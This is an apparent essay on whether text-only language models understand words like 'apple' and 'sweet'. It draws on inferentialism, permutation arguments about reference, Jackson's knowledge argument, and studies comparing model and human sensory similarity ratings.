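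For Robert Brandom, meaning depends on the inferences people ought to make, not just on those they do make. Someone who asserts something takes on a commitment that others can challenge and ask them to justify. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) uses this theory against language models, arguing that they produce possible moves in this exchange of claims and reasons, while humans decide which moves are legitimate. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) similarly holds that truth and meaning arise only in the interaction between a model and whoever talks with it. Neither objection does much to support the apple argument, since a being could take responsibility for what it said about apples without ever having bitten into one.

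### Postage stamps and prime numbers

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) use conceptual roles to defend text-only models. They point out that a postage stamp could be made of glass, be too small to see, exist only as an entry in a computer, or be a scent used by ants. We would recognise all these as stamps, although we had never considered them before, because we know how stamps relate to letters, payment and delivery. Similarly, most of us can't say what force or mass ultimately is, but f = ma means something to us because it relates force, mass and acceleration.

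They also borrow an example of a category that sounds arbitrary, "prime numbers or apples". It makes sense once we hear of Wilma, a number theorist who grew up on an apple farm and likes to talk about both. We can then group them because of what we know about Wilma, not because of anything that apples and primes have in common.

Piantadosi and Hill think text can reveal conceptual roles because people's concepts helped to produce it. Similarly, astronomers can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produces them. A record can also contain more information than it seems to. In 1980 Norman Packard and his colleagues showed that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a system with several dimensions from measurements along one. AlphaFold, a network that predicts protein shapes, had never received data on zinc ions, but it often arranged parts of a protein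 correctly around the place where one would sit.

These examples make it plausible that a model could learn conceptual roles from text, but not that it learns all of them. Piantadosi and Hill say that we have to examine a model's internal states to find out, because we can't tell from its training data or design. They accept that text-only models lack parts of the human role of many concepts, and that perception and action may lead to the richest understanding, but they see this as a matter of degree. People's concept of water already had meaning before they learned that water is H₂O, and learning this made it richer. By the same reasoning, tasting an apple would enrich a concept of apples that already meant something to the model.

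The theory has trouble explaining how different people can share a concept. If every inference contributes to a concept's meaning, then a blind person and a sighted person mean different things by "apple", and so do any two people who disagree about apple pie. Chalmers avoids this by counting only some inferences as part of a concept's meaning, such as the one from "bachelor" to "unmarried" but not the one from "bachelor" to "untidy". However, he admits that he can't yet say which inferences count without relying on the idea of meaning that the theory is supposed to explain.

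### Relabelling the network

A more serious difficulty is that the same pattern of relations can fit very different things. Mendelovici and Bourget (2022) state this objection in *Consciousness and Intentionality*, using a method from Hilary Putnam.

Suppose that a system's world contains only an apple, a lemon and a brick. The system has three names, a, b and c, and two general terms, F and S. We read F as "is a fruit" and S as "is sweet". The system accepts that a is both F and S, that b is F but not S, that c is neither, and that everything S is F. Now swap the apple and the brick wherever they occur in our reading:

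| Symbol | Our reading | Reading after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| a | The apple | The brick |
| b | The lemon | The lemon |
| c | The brick | The apple |
| F is true of | The apple and the lemon | The brick and the lemon |
| S is true of | The apple | The brick |

Everything the system accepts is still true on the new reading. Now a refers to the brick, which is both F and S, and c refers to the apple, which is neither. The system's inferences also remain valid, so nothing in its pattern of relations shows whether a stands for the apple or the brick.

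The trick works for any number of things. Let π be a rule that replaces each thing with another, one for one. If a name stood for x, let it now stand for π(x), and if a term was true of certain things, let it now be true of their replacements. Then

π(x) ∈ π(F) exactly when x ∈ F

where F is the set of things the term was true of, and π(F) is the set of their replacements. Every simple sentence therefore keeps its truth value, and so does every sentence built from simple ones by logic. Mendelovici and Bourget extend the method to merely possible situations, and *The Price of Inscrutability* extends such arguments to a setting rich enough for natural language. Kuhn (2024), in *The Content of Inference*, concludes that, on standard assumptions about meaning, relations between symbols can fix the meaning of logical words and the number of things in the world, but nothing else. He compares this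 to an objection that Max Newman made in 1928 to Bertrand Russell's view that science reveals only the structure of the world.

The objection may not matter much for numbers. Arguably, being seven is just coming after six and before eight, so a system that has the whole pattern of numbers is missing nothing. The same argument doesn't work for apples, because being an apple involves much more than having a place in a pattern.

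### Replies to the relabelling objection

Piantadosi and Hill would probably reply that the objection shows only that relations don't fix reference, which they regard as an optional part of a concept's role. That reply works for "wit" or "perpetual motion machine", which have no object to point at, but it works badly for "Apples float", which is true or false because of what apples do. If a theory leaves open whether that sentence is about apples or bricks, it is missing something important.

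Another reply is that some readings are more natural than others. Fruits form a real kind, whereas the set containing a brick and a lemon doesn't, so perhaps F should stand for fruits. Mendelovici and Bourget answer that it is unclear why real kinds should determine what our symbols mean. They also doubt that replacing strict logical relations with probabilities would help, and Kuhn argues that swaps would still be possible if we did.

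On a long-armed version of the theory, a stands for the apple partly because apples cause the system to use it. This blocks the swap, because bricks don't have that effect. Mendelovici and Bourget object that causes sometimes give the wrong content. A tendency to reflect certain wavelengths causes our experience of red, but that tendency seems quite unlike the vivid quality we take ourselves to see. They propose instead that content comes from felt experience. If that is right, a system that feels nothing has no contents, whatever the pattern of its symbols.

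But their objection about red doesn't obviously apply to "apple", because the causal chain behind that word does lead back to apples. For a text-only model, the word's history of use could determine which things it refers to, while its conceptual role determines how much the model knows about them.

### Two tiers of content

Chalmers accepts the relabelling objection against any theory that uses inference to explain all content. He proposes a first tier of basic concepts whose content doesn't come from their place in the whole network. Some come from direct awareness, such as concepts of colour, of conscious experience, and perhaps of space. Others are structural, such as "number" and "law". Nearly all other concepts belong to a second tier and get their content from inferential links to the first.

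If S in the example really does mean "sweet" because the system has tasted sweet things, the swap in the table fails, since it would make the brick sweet. But we could still swap the lemon and the brick. Then b would be the brick, F would be true of the apple and the brick, and everything the system accepts would remain true. To block this swap too, we can give the system a term that really means "yellow" and have it accept that only b is yellow. Now a has to be the apple and b the lemon, which leaves c as the brick. Since the system accepts that a and b are F and c is not, F has to be true of the two fruits, even though nobody fixed its meaning directly.

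Kuhn argues that in any such combined theory the fixed concepts alone determine what the others mean. In this example they don't, because nothing would connect F to the lemon unless the system accepted that b is both yellow and F. His objection is stronger when the fixed concepts don't distinguish between things, as with two lemons that look and taste the same. In *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, Chalmers discusses a related puzzle from the philosopher Robbie Williams about things too far away to perceive. Chalmers replies that once "one metre apart" has a fixed content, a thinker can chain such distances together and think about something 200 metres away. Position could distinguish the lemons in the same way.

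This defence of conceptual roles depends heavily on experience, which is awkward for the pure thinker. Its first tier lacks most of the concepts that come from direct awareness, though it keeps the structural ones and perhaps an awareness of its own thoughts. When the pure thinker supposes that something causes its thoughts, "cause" must already mean cause, or the relabelling objection applies again. Chalmers suggests that structural concepts may get their content either from a kind of intellectual awareness or from their distinctive roles in reasoning. He concedes that the second option faces some of the usual problems for inference-based theories.

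A text-only model would be in a similar position if it could think but had no sensory experience. Its "sweet" would lack the content that fixed S in the example. Its "apple" couldn't get its reference through links to sweetness, colour and shape, so the reference would have to come from the people whose words the model learned.

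## Knowing what an apple tastes like

Philosophers who ask what someone misses when she knows a quality only from descriptions usually start with Mary, the colour scientist in the black-and-white room. According to *Frank Jackson, Latter Day Physicalist* in The Philosophers' Magazine, there are more than a thousand papers about what Mary did or didn't know.

Jackson (1982) introduced Mary in *Epiphenomenal Qualia*. She studies the world from inside a room, through a black-and-white television, and learns every physical fact about what happens when people see ripe tomatoes or say that the sky is blue. Then she leaves the room and sees colours, and it seems obvious that she learns something. Jackson used the story to argue against physicalism, the doctrine that the world is entirely physical. He thought the same argument would work for taste, and tasting a lemon was one of his examples of an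 experience that physical information can't convey.

So imagine a food chemist who has lived on a feeding tube since birth and has never tasted or smelled food. She knows which sugars and acids an apple contains, how they act on the tongue, and what happens in the brain of someone who bites into one and says "delicious". One day she takes a bite herself. If we adapt the premises that Jackson (1986) set out in *What Mary Didn't Know*, the argument runs as follows:

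1. Before her first bite, the chemist knows every physical fact about people who eat apples.
2. At her first bite, she learns something about those people, namely what apples have tasted like to them all along.
3. So there are truths about those people that are not physical facts.

The premises are about other people because there are no facts about the chemist's own experience of apples until she bites one. Jackson adds that Mary's powers of imagination don't matter. He claims that she wouldn't know what red looks like, even if she could picture it.

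The apple argument requires only that a person learns something from biting an apple that no amount of reading could teach, not that physicalism is false. Philosophers disagree about what the person learns.

### What the first bite teaches

Jackson thought that Mary learns a new fact. The philosopher Paul Churchland objected that the same argument would count against theories that include non-physical qualities as well as against physicalism. If a lecturer on Mary's television believed in such qualities and told her all about them, she would still learn something when she left the room. Jackson replied that lectures could tell her some things about these qualities but not everything. She could learn, for instance, that yellow differs from blue nearly as much as white does from black. His reply matters for language models because they have learned from many descriptions of how apples taste,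 as well as from chemistry. If he was right, those descriptions convey how the taste compares with others but not the taste itself.

A more awkward problem comes from Jackson's view that such qualities have no effect on the physical world. If so, the taste of the apple doesn't make the chemist exclaim that she finally knows what people were talking about, so her exclamation is poor evidence that she has learned a new fact. A language model's ignorance of that fact could also never explain a mistake in anything it wrote. Jackson changed his mind in the late 1990s and now defends physicalism, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*.

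David Lewis thought that the chemist gains abilities but no information. His example in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (1983) is Vegemite, a yeast-based spread. Someone who knows what it tastes like can recognise it, imagine it, and predict whether she would want a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. Lessons don't give people these abilities, but we wouldn't expect a lecture to teach someone to juggle either. Lewis credits the idea to Laurence Nemirow and developed it further in *What Experience Teaches* (1988).

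Lewis also describes a machine that combines a data bank, which stores what people tell it and reasons about it, with a device that makes a template of each pattern it encounters and uses the template to recognise that pattern later. The machine may be unable to make a template from a description alone. Lewis says that if it has a full description of a pattern but no template, it lacks an ability but no information, or at most it lacks the information in a usable form. He suggests that people may be rather like that. He also allows that knowing a taste doesn't strictly require having had the experience, since someone who had never tasted Vegemite could come to know its taste if artificial means produced traces of the experience in her.

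Jackson answered with a story in which Mary once heard a lecture on whether we can know other people's minds. After seeing her first tomato, she thinks she now knows what other people experience, then remembers the lecture and begins to doubt that she does. Her abilities stay the same throughout, so she can't be wondering about those. She seems to be wondering whether she has learned a fact. *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten* objects that Lewis reverses the order, because Mary needs to know what red is like before she can imagine or remember it.

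Stanley and Williamson's view that know-how is knowledge of facts would also undermine Lewis's answer. *Lewis on Materialism and Experience* (2015) suggests that Lewis could reply. Part of the reply may be Schwarz's point in *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not* that most critics misread what Lewis means by "information". In the postscript, gaining information means ruling out possibilities that were open before. The chemist could come to know something in an everyday sense without ruling anything out.

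Earl Conee argues that someone who bites an apple for the first time becomes acquainted with its taste, much as a traveller becomes acquainted with a city she has only read about. But "acquaintance" can mean either a kind of knowledge or just having the experience. If it is knowledge, it may include facts after all. If it is just the experience, Conee is claiming only that the person has a new experience, which nobody denied.

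Brian Loar and others think that the chemist gains a new concept for a fact she already knew. She knew that apples produce a certain brain state in people who eat them, and she can now think of that state as "this taste", much as a cook can learn to think of table salt as sodium chloride. The new concept has to explain why the bite seems so informative, and critics suspect that any concept that can will bring in something non-physical. Derek Ball objects instead that Mary could already have had such concepts in her room. According to *Notes to Qualia* (Nida-Rümelin and O Conaill 2019), he thinks this would be possible even if she belonged to no community of speakers.

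Daniel Dennett denies that someone who knew every physical fact would have anything left to learn. He imagines someone trying to trick Mary by showing her a blue banana. She scans her own brain, sees that it is responding as other people's brains do to blue, and isn't fooled. If someone gave the chemist a slice of pear and called it apple, she could detect the trick the same way. But this shows only that the chemist could identify the taste while having it, not that she knew beforehand what it would be like. Dennett argues more persuasively that none of us can really imagine knowing every physical fact, so we shouldn't put much trust in our sense that the chemist would be surprised.

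Each answer implies something different about a text-only model:

| What the chemist gains | Defender | What the model would lack |
|---|---|---|
| A new fact | Jackson, until the late 1990s | A truth about how apples taste to people |
| New abilities | Lewis, Nemirow | The ability to recognise, remember or imagine the taste |
| Acquaintance | Conee | Direct familiarity with the taste |
| A new concept for an old fact | Loar | One way of thinking about the taste |
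| Nothing | Dennett | Only the physical facts it hasn't learned |

Dennett's answer is the most favorable to machines in principle, but it offers the least support for existing models because it requires knowing every physical fact, and no model has that knowledge about anything.

On all five answers, everything the chemist lacks before she bites concerns the taste. The bite gives her no reason to revise her beliefs about grafting, the price of cider, the history of the Granny Smith or the chemistry of ripening. The story therefore supports the claim that a system without taste has a partial understanding of apples, with taste as the missing part. It can't show that a language model understands the rest, because the chemist is a conscious person and the story starts from the premise that she understands what she reads.

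### "Apple" and "sweet"

Not knowing what something tastes like matters more for understanding some words than others. Taste is one of many things to know about an apple, but "sweet" names a taste, so someone who doesn't know what sweetness is like is missing the main thing. They may still know that sugar causes it, that it offsets sourness, and that too much of it spoils a sauce.

Chalmers calls this partial understanding. The chemist knows more about sweetness than almost anyone, but even a four-year-old knows better than she does what it tastes like. Whether her knowledge counts as understanding depends partly on why we are asking. It counts if we want to know whether she can follow a recipe, explain why unripe apples taste sour or get a joke about artificial sweeteners, but not if we want her to taste a pie and tell us whether it needs more sugar.

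Another of Jackson's examples suggests that we shouldn't set the standard for understanding too high. Fred sees two colours where everyone else sees one. He can sort a batch of ripe tomatoes into two groups, and if we mix them up while he is blindfolded, he can take the blindfold off and sort them into the same groups again. Compared with Fred, we are all colour-blind, and we can't learn what the extra colour looks like by studying his brain. But nobody would conclude that the rest of us don't understand tomatoes, or that "red" means nothing when we say it.

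A text-only model is missing much more than one colour. Chalmers suggests that multimodal models might fully grasp words like "red", but only if they have sensory experience, and receiving image files doesn't guarantee that they do.

### Whether people have direct access to apples

Some defenders of AI systems reply that people are in much the same position as the machines. The blogger who asked how an AI system can be said to understand apples argues that our brains receive only electrical signals, never the apples themselves, and that our minds produce the sweetness and redness. Kant held that we can't know what a thing is like apart from how it appears to us. An AI system also receives representations, but they represent our experience. It has no access to that experience except through them, just as we have no access to the apple except through our experience. On this view, it would be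 hypocritical to say that the system understands nothing because its access is indirect.

Gomes and Shyam make a related point without relying on Kant. They say that people have no "immaculate" access to the world either. We begin by coordinating our use of a few words, then build theories that needn't mention how we started.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that understanding requires unmediated contact with things, because nobody has such contact. But it doesn't put the chemist in the same position as people who eat apples. The taste of an apple is part of our experience, not hidden behind it. People have the taste but not the apple in itself, while a text-only model has neither. The blogger accepts this difference and compares us to mystics, who are aware of something that others can't comprehend. The conclusion is that an AI system understands differently from us, not that it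 understands as much.

### Choosing a fruit you have never tasted

Not knowing how a food tastes can make it hard to decide whether to choose it. In her talk *The Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2014) imagines a traveller in Thailand choosing between pineapple, which she likes, and durian, a notoriously smelly Southeast Asian fruit she has never tried. People have compared eating durian to having vanilla ice cream next to a sewer, but she can't learn from such descriptions how it will taste to her.

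Decision theory recommends the option with the highest expected utility, which we find by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The traveller might give the taste of pineapple a 7. Paul argues that the traveller can't give any number to the taste of durian, so she can't choose by asking which taste she prefers. She could still order durian out of curiosity. But Paul thinks the same problem arises in choices that matter far more, such as whether a person born deaf should get a cochlear implant, or whether to have a first child.

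The traveller could use other people's ratings instead. Suppose 40% of people with similar tastes give durian a 10 and the rest give it a 1. Its expected value is then

0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6

and she should order the pineapple. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of her book on the subject, Paul accepts that we can decide this way and that other people's reports give us some information. She finds the method unsatisfying because it leaves out what the experience would be like for the person choosing.

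A language model can only use the second method, but it may use it well. Even chefs disagree about durian, so a model that has learned from thousands of reviews may advise the traveller better than a friend who loves it. The model can't check its advice against a taste of its own, but this hardly matters for a breakfast order.

### Pain, grief and moral judgement

Lacking the experience may matter much more when the subject is suffering. How pain feels is most of what pain is and the main reason it is wrong to cause it, whereas taste is a small part of what an apple is. Jackson's list of things that physical information leaves out includes "the hurtfulness of pains". Someone who had never felt pain could know that burns damage skin, that people scream when burned, and that nearly everyone condemns burning them, but she might still not see what was so bad about it.

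The disagreement over Mary matters in the case of pain. If Jackson's original view was right, she would be missing a fact about pain, perhaps the most morally important one. If Lewis was right, she could have all the information about pain, including what makes it bad, but she couldn't imagine herself in the sufferer's place.

She could also take other people's word that pain is terrible, as Putnam took botanists' word about elms. But relying on others' word seems to give us less in ethics than in botany. A man who avoids cruelty only because others have told him it is wrong behaves well, but we would hesitate to say he understands why it is wrong.

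The psychologist M. J. Crockett goes further in *What AI Can't Know*, an essay of December 2026 in the Buddhist magazine Lion's Roar. Crockett argues that ethical wisdom is embodied, that people develop it in relationships with one another, and that nobody can program compassion into a machine. Crockett describes lying under aspens with their teacher, the Zen priest Joan Halifax, a few days before Halifax had heart surgery, and worrying for weeks afterwards that they had been too distracted to be fully there. Crockett says that a chatbot can quote any sutra at any hour, but "you can't lie in the grass with a chatbot".

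The example clearly shows that being with someone is valuable and that a chatbot can't do it, but it is less clear that a chatbot therefore lacks ethical understanding. A letter from a wise friend can't lie in the grass either, but it may still show that the friend understands.

Crockett would probably say that the friend learned her wisdom by living among people. Dorfler and Cuthbert (2024) give this some support. They say that people make moral decisions by intuition and use ethical theories only to explain themselves afterwards, and they conclude that we should leave most moral issues to humans. But intuition can mislead. *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* takes its title from a kind of case psychologists use to study moral judgement, in which people strongly condemn an act that breaks a taboo but harms no one. Such cases suggest that feelings drive much of our moral judgement, but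 they don't suggest that feelings improve it.

Language models already give moral advice that people think highly of. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) found that people judged a model's moral expertise to be comparable to an expert ethicist's. Harvard's Ash Center has publicised a warning from researchers against treating the models as genuine ethical advisers. They want models to tell users when values conflict instead of confidently recommending a course of action.

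In a November 2026 talk that Ross (2026) describes in *How did we come to expect so much from AI machines*, Crockett gave a further reason to distrust such comparisons, saying that experiments on computers capture only a sliver of human capacities. One common test of generosity gives people $10 and asks whether they want to share it with an anonymous stranger. It doesn't measure whether they would sit up all night with a sick neighbour. By the same reasoning, a high rating for written advice shows that the advice reads well but doesn't show that its source would know what to do at a sick person's bedside.

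People often respond well to suffering they have never experienced. A hospice nurse can care well for dying patients without ever having been close to death, and a midwife who has never given birth can help women through labour. A good friend who has never lost a partner can comfort a widow by listening, remembering the anniversary and not telling her that time heals. Someone who has been widowed may give her bad advice by assuming that her grief must be like their own. These cases show that people can understand a good deal about how to respond to a kind of suffering they haven't had themselves.

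These cases don't show that someone could understand grief without ever having suffered. The nurse has been frightened and in pain, and can draw on those experiences. Jackson mentions Hume's idea that a person who has seen some shades of blue can work out what another shade would look like, and perhaps people do the same with grief. A system that has never felt anything would have nothing to start from, like a reader of Harnad's dictionary who knows none of the words.

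Having felt pain is also not enough for moral understanding. A torturer knows what pain is like and uses that knowledge to cause more of it. He lacks concern for his victim, and feeling more pain himself would not necessarily make him care. Felt experience may still be necessary for fully grasping why suffering matters. If so, a system that feels nothing might give a grieving person excellent advice but still have to take it on trust that her grief is bad for her.

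## What models trained on text learn about taste, colour and touch

Jackson accepted that lectures could teach Mary how colours compare, though not what any of them looks like. A language model's training text contains a lot of this kind of material, including recipes and wine reviews. Psychologists and computer scientists have tried to measure how much models learn from it, usually by asking models and people the same questions and comparing the answers.

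### How sentences carry tastes

Text contains information about tastes because tastes affect what people write. Lemons are sour, so people write "sour" near "lemon" more often than "salty". People also tend to use similar sentences to describe things that taste alike, so a program that only counts words may be able to identify which tastes are alike.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The first table shows how often each of four taste words appears near four other words in a short text.

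| | "lemon" | "coffee" | "cake" | "sea" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sweet | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| sour | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| bitter | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| salty | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Each row is a vector. The distance between two words is the sum of the differences between their rows, so "sour" and "bitter" are 2 + 3 + 0 + 0 = 5 apart. Suppose we also ask people to taste the four flavours and rank the six pairs from most alike (1) to least alike (6).

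| Pair | Distance in the text | Rank in the text | Rank given by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| sour, bitter | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| sweet, sour | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| sweet, bitter | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| sour, salty | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| bitter, salty | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| sweet, salty | 10 | 6 | 6 |

A common measure of how well two rankings agree is Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a pair's two ranks and n is the number of pairs. The squared differences add up to 10, so ρ = 1 − 60/210, or about 0.71. The ranking from the text is correct at both ends of the list but makes "sweet" and "sour" look slightly too similar. Real text has similar distortions. For example, "sweet" and "sour" taste different, but both turn up near "pork" because of a popular dish.

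Even the form of a word may carry some sensory information. *Words that make SENSE* (2026) predicted sensory ratings from the vectors that models learn for words, then tested the predictions on made-up words. When the predictions linked a made-up word to hearing, people tended to do the same (correlation 0.69). The correlation was 0.54 for taste but only 0.18 for smell, which could easily be chance.

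### Colour codes and compass points

*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), by Mostafa Abdou and colleagues, looked for this kind of structure in colour words. The researchers compared distances between models' vectors for colour words with distances in CIELAB, a coordinate system that places colours further apart the more different they look. The match was modest but real, and better for warm colours than for cool ones. Simple counts of neighbouring words also contained part of the structure, so finding it doesn't require a very sophisticated network.

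In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested whether a language model could connect colour words to the numerical codes computers use for colours. Each code gives the amounts of red, green and blue, so pure red is (255, 0, 0). They showed GPT-3 the codes and names of some basic colours and many shades of red, then gave it codes for other colours, such as navy blue, and asked for their names. They did the same with compass directions, representing each by the position of a 1 in a grid of zeros. After seeing examples of north and east, the model had to name south and west.

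GPT-3's first answer was right for 23% of the new colours and 30% of the new directions. Random guessing would be right 13% of the time for the eight directions and almost never for the 367 colour names. The scoring was generous, since "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red". Four smaller models did much worse.

GPT-3 might have memorised colour codes from web pages. To check, Patel and Pavlick rotated the colours, so that every name had the wrong code but the relations among the colours stayed the same. They also rotated directions. Someone told that east is now north will conclude that west is now south, because she knows how the directions relate. GPT-3 did almost as well after the rotation, scoring 21% for colours and 29% for directions. When the researchers shuffled the names at random, its scores fell to 11% and 8%.

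These scores are low by current standards, but the rotations matter for the relabelling objection that a pattern of relations can't determine what its parts stand for. After a few examples of how the pattern was oriented, GPT-3 could sometimes infer the rest. However, the codes and grids were also text, so GPT-3 learned to connect one set of symbols with another without seeing any colours.

### Six senses in writing

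Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison to sounds and tastes in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*. They described two stimuli in writing to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, gave three examples of human ratings, and asked how similar the two were on a scale from 0 to 1. They compared the models' average answers with data from people who had seen, heard or tasted the real things. The best model's correlation with the human data was 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for loudness and colour, 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for timbre, the quality that distinguishes an oboe from a violin playing the same note.

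The taste data came from an older experiment on ten flavours, including salt, sugar, artificial sweetener and bitter quinine, in which people sometimes mistook one flavour for another. Marjieh and colleagues turned these mistakes into similarities with the formula

s = √(p_xy p_yx / (p_xx p_yy))

where p_xy is how often people took flavour x for flavour y, and p_xx is how often they recognised x correctly. For instance, if people recognised sugar and sweetener 60% of the time and took each for the other 30% of the time, the similarity would be √(0.09/0.36) = 0.5.

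The models could not have memorised the human ratings of pitch and consonants, because the researchers had only recently collected them. But they could have applied textbook knowledge. GPT-4 explained its pitch ratings by octaves and frequency ratios, which a deaf person with a book on music theory could also do. The three highest scores were for pitch, loudness and colour, which numbers can describe precisely. No simple formula relates "quinine" to "salt", so the lower score for taste may be a better guide to what ordinary text conveys about a sensation. Some of the shortfall may also come from the human data, since the agreement between two halves of the group that rated consonants was only 0.46.

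How GPT-4 categorises colours also depends on the language of the question. When the researchers asked it to name colour codes in Russian, it gave light and dark blue different names, as Russian speakers do.

### Flowers, feet and four thousand words

The most extensive evidence that text leaves something out comes from Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They used existing surveys in which thousands of people had rated words on numerical scales. Seven scales covered qualities not tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine a word's meaning is. Six measured how strongly people experience the meaning through a given sense, such as smell, and counted sensations inside the body as a sense. Five measured how much people experience it by acting with a given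 part of the body, such as the foot or mouth. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini rated about 4,400 of the same words.

In the first version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), GPT-4's median correlation with people was 0.77 on the general scales and 0.57 on the sensory and motor ones, compared with 0.64 and 0.35 for GPT-3.5. The researchers also tested whether each model agreed with an individual person as well as one person agrees with another, which is a stricter standard. In the 2025 version, GPT-4 met this standard on all seven general scales, four of the six senses and two of the five body parts. The four models together met it in 16 of 28 cases on the general scales, 4 of 24 on the senses and 2 of 20 on the body parts.

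GPT-4's ratings matched people's on some senses, including taste, but fell short on hearing, smell, and actions of the mouth, feet and torso. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may rarely describe movements in writing, or that concepts of movement may depend more on having moved. We can't tell from the ratings which explanation is right. The first would fit the idea that most people know how hard to squeeze an apple but couldn't put it into words.

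These scales also don't measure understanding very directly. A model can rate a flower highly for smell from the fact that people smell flowers, without representing what the smell is like, so matching human ratings is not enough for understanding. Matching them isn't necessary either, since someone born without a sense of smell might truthfully give "flower" a zero, and two gardeners might disagree about how much they experience flowers with their torsos. When the researchers asked how much the model experienced something, it kept answering that it had no body, so they had to ask how much "human beings" do. The models were therefore predicting what people would report, not reporting their own experience as the human raters were.

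### Whether pictures help

Unlike GPT-3.5 and PaLM, GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images. Xu and colleagues found that the newer models improved most on the scales most closely related to sight. In the first version of the study, for example, the correlation between the model's and people's ratings of how visual words are rose from 0.27 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76 for GPT-4. How closely a scale was related to sight accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. The models also improved on touch, perhaps because we can feel many of the things we see.

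But GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways, including its size. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved no more at judging colours than at judging pitch or taste, which suggests that the improvement came from better learning from text. In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) tried to make a fairer comparison by choosing GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which they thought were similar in size, though GPT-4o could also process audio and video. They had both models rate 3,611 words and compared the ratings with people's. The last column shows how well two groups of ten people agreed with each other.

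| Sense | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Two groups of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sight | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Hearing | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Touch | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Taste | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Smell | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

The extra kinds of input brought no clear benefit, even for hearing, and GPT-4o did much worse on sight. Both models matched people on taste and smell, but that was easier because people agree less about these senses. GPT-4o also tended to give high ratings for several senses at once. It rated "teatime" 4.4 out of 5 for taste and 3.8 for smell, while people gave it 2.67 and 1.81.

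Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how these models differ, so neither comparison can isolate the effect of images. A proper test would compare two models that differ only in whether they were trained on images.

Another experiment improved a model's sensory ratings without giving it any new kind of input. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) further trained GPT-4o-mini on people's sensory and motor ratings of about 2,400 English words. They then compared the model's distances between words with people's, as in the example of the four tastes, but with 11 ratings for each word. The correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the correlation on English words to 0.58. On the taste scale alone, the correlation rose less, from 0.36 to 0.56. The researchers think this is because people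 rate most words close to zero for taste, which leaves the model little to learn from.

So a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model needs to be able to taste. It may already have much of the information but use the rating scale differently from people. Or it may have learned something new from the ratings, which came from people who can taste. The first explanation fits another finding better. When the researchers trained the model on sensory questions and answers instead of ratings, its ratings improved much less. What it learned seems to have been closely tied to the kind of task.

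### A nose for names

Smell is an especially hard test. *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models* (Makri, Minsky and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 model configurations on 1,010 questions about smell. Some questions asked which of two substances smells stronger or more pleasant, and others asked which of four words best describes a substance. The best configuration answered 64.4% correctly, which is not very impressive because many of the questions had only two options.

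Each question came in two versions, one with the substances' common names and the other with strings of characters that encode their molecular structure. Models did better with names, by about 7 percentage points on average and by almost 19 in one case. A name lets a model draw on whatever people have written about the substance, whereas with the structure alone it may have to work out the smell. That can be difficult even for chemists, because small differences in structure can change the smell. One form of the molecule carvone smells of spearmint, and its mirror image smells of caraway.

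The test doesn't involve smelling anything, so it mostly measures knowledge of chemistry. A perfumer with an excellent nose might do badly if she had never learned the names of the molecules. Makri and colleagues note that specialised networks can already describe a molecule's smell from its structure about as well as people can. These networks learned from descriptions by people who can smell.

### What comes to mind

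In all these experiments, the question specifies which sense to consider. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) also looked at what models mention when the question doesn't specify a sense. People asked what comes to mind when they hear "art" might mention a painting, a feeling of awe or a concert they loved. The researchers gave 21 models 293 abstract nouns and asked for four such properties for each noun. Another model sorted the answers into four categories: sensing and acting, inner states and emotions, social matters, and associations with other words. For each noun, the researchers compared how often the models' and people's answers fell into each category.

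No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.37, compared with an estimated correlation of about 0.97 between two groups of people. The models mentioned feelings less often than people did and gave more word associations, such as near-synonyms. They also resembled one another far more than they resembled people. A second experiment, with 236 other abstract words, gave similar results. For concrete words, the best correlation was 0.53, still well below the level for people.

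This result seems weaker evidence than it looks that models don't connect abstract ideas with experience as we do, because the ranking of the models makes it hard to treat the score as a measure of understanding. Llama 3.1 70B and the small model Qwen3 8B scored highest, at about 0.37, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.30 and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.26. If the score measured understanding, Qwen3 8B would understand justice better than Claude Opus 4.6 does, which is very hard to believe.

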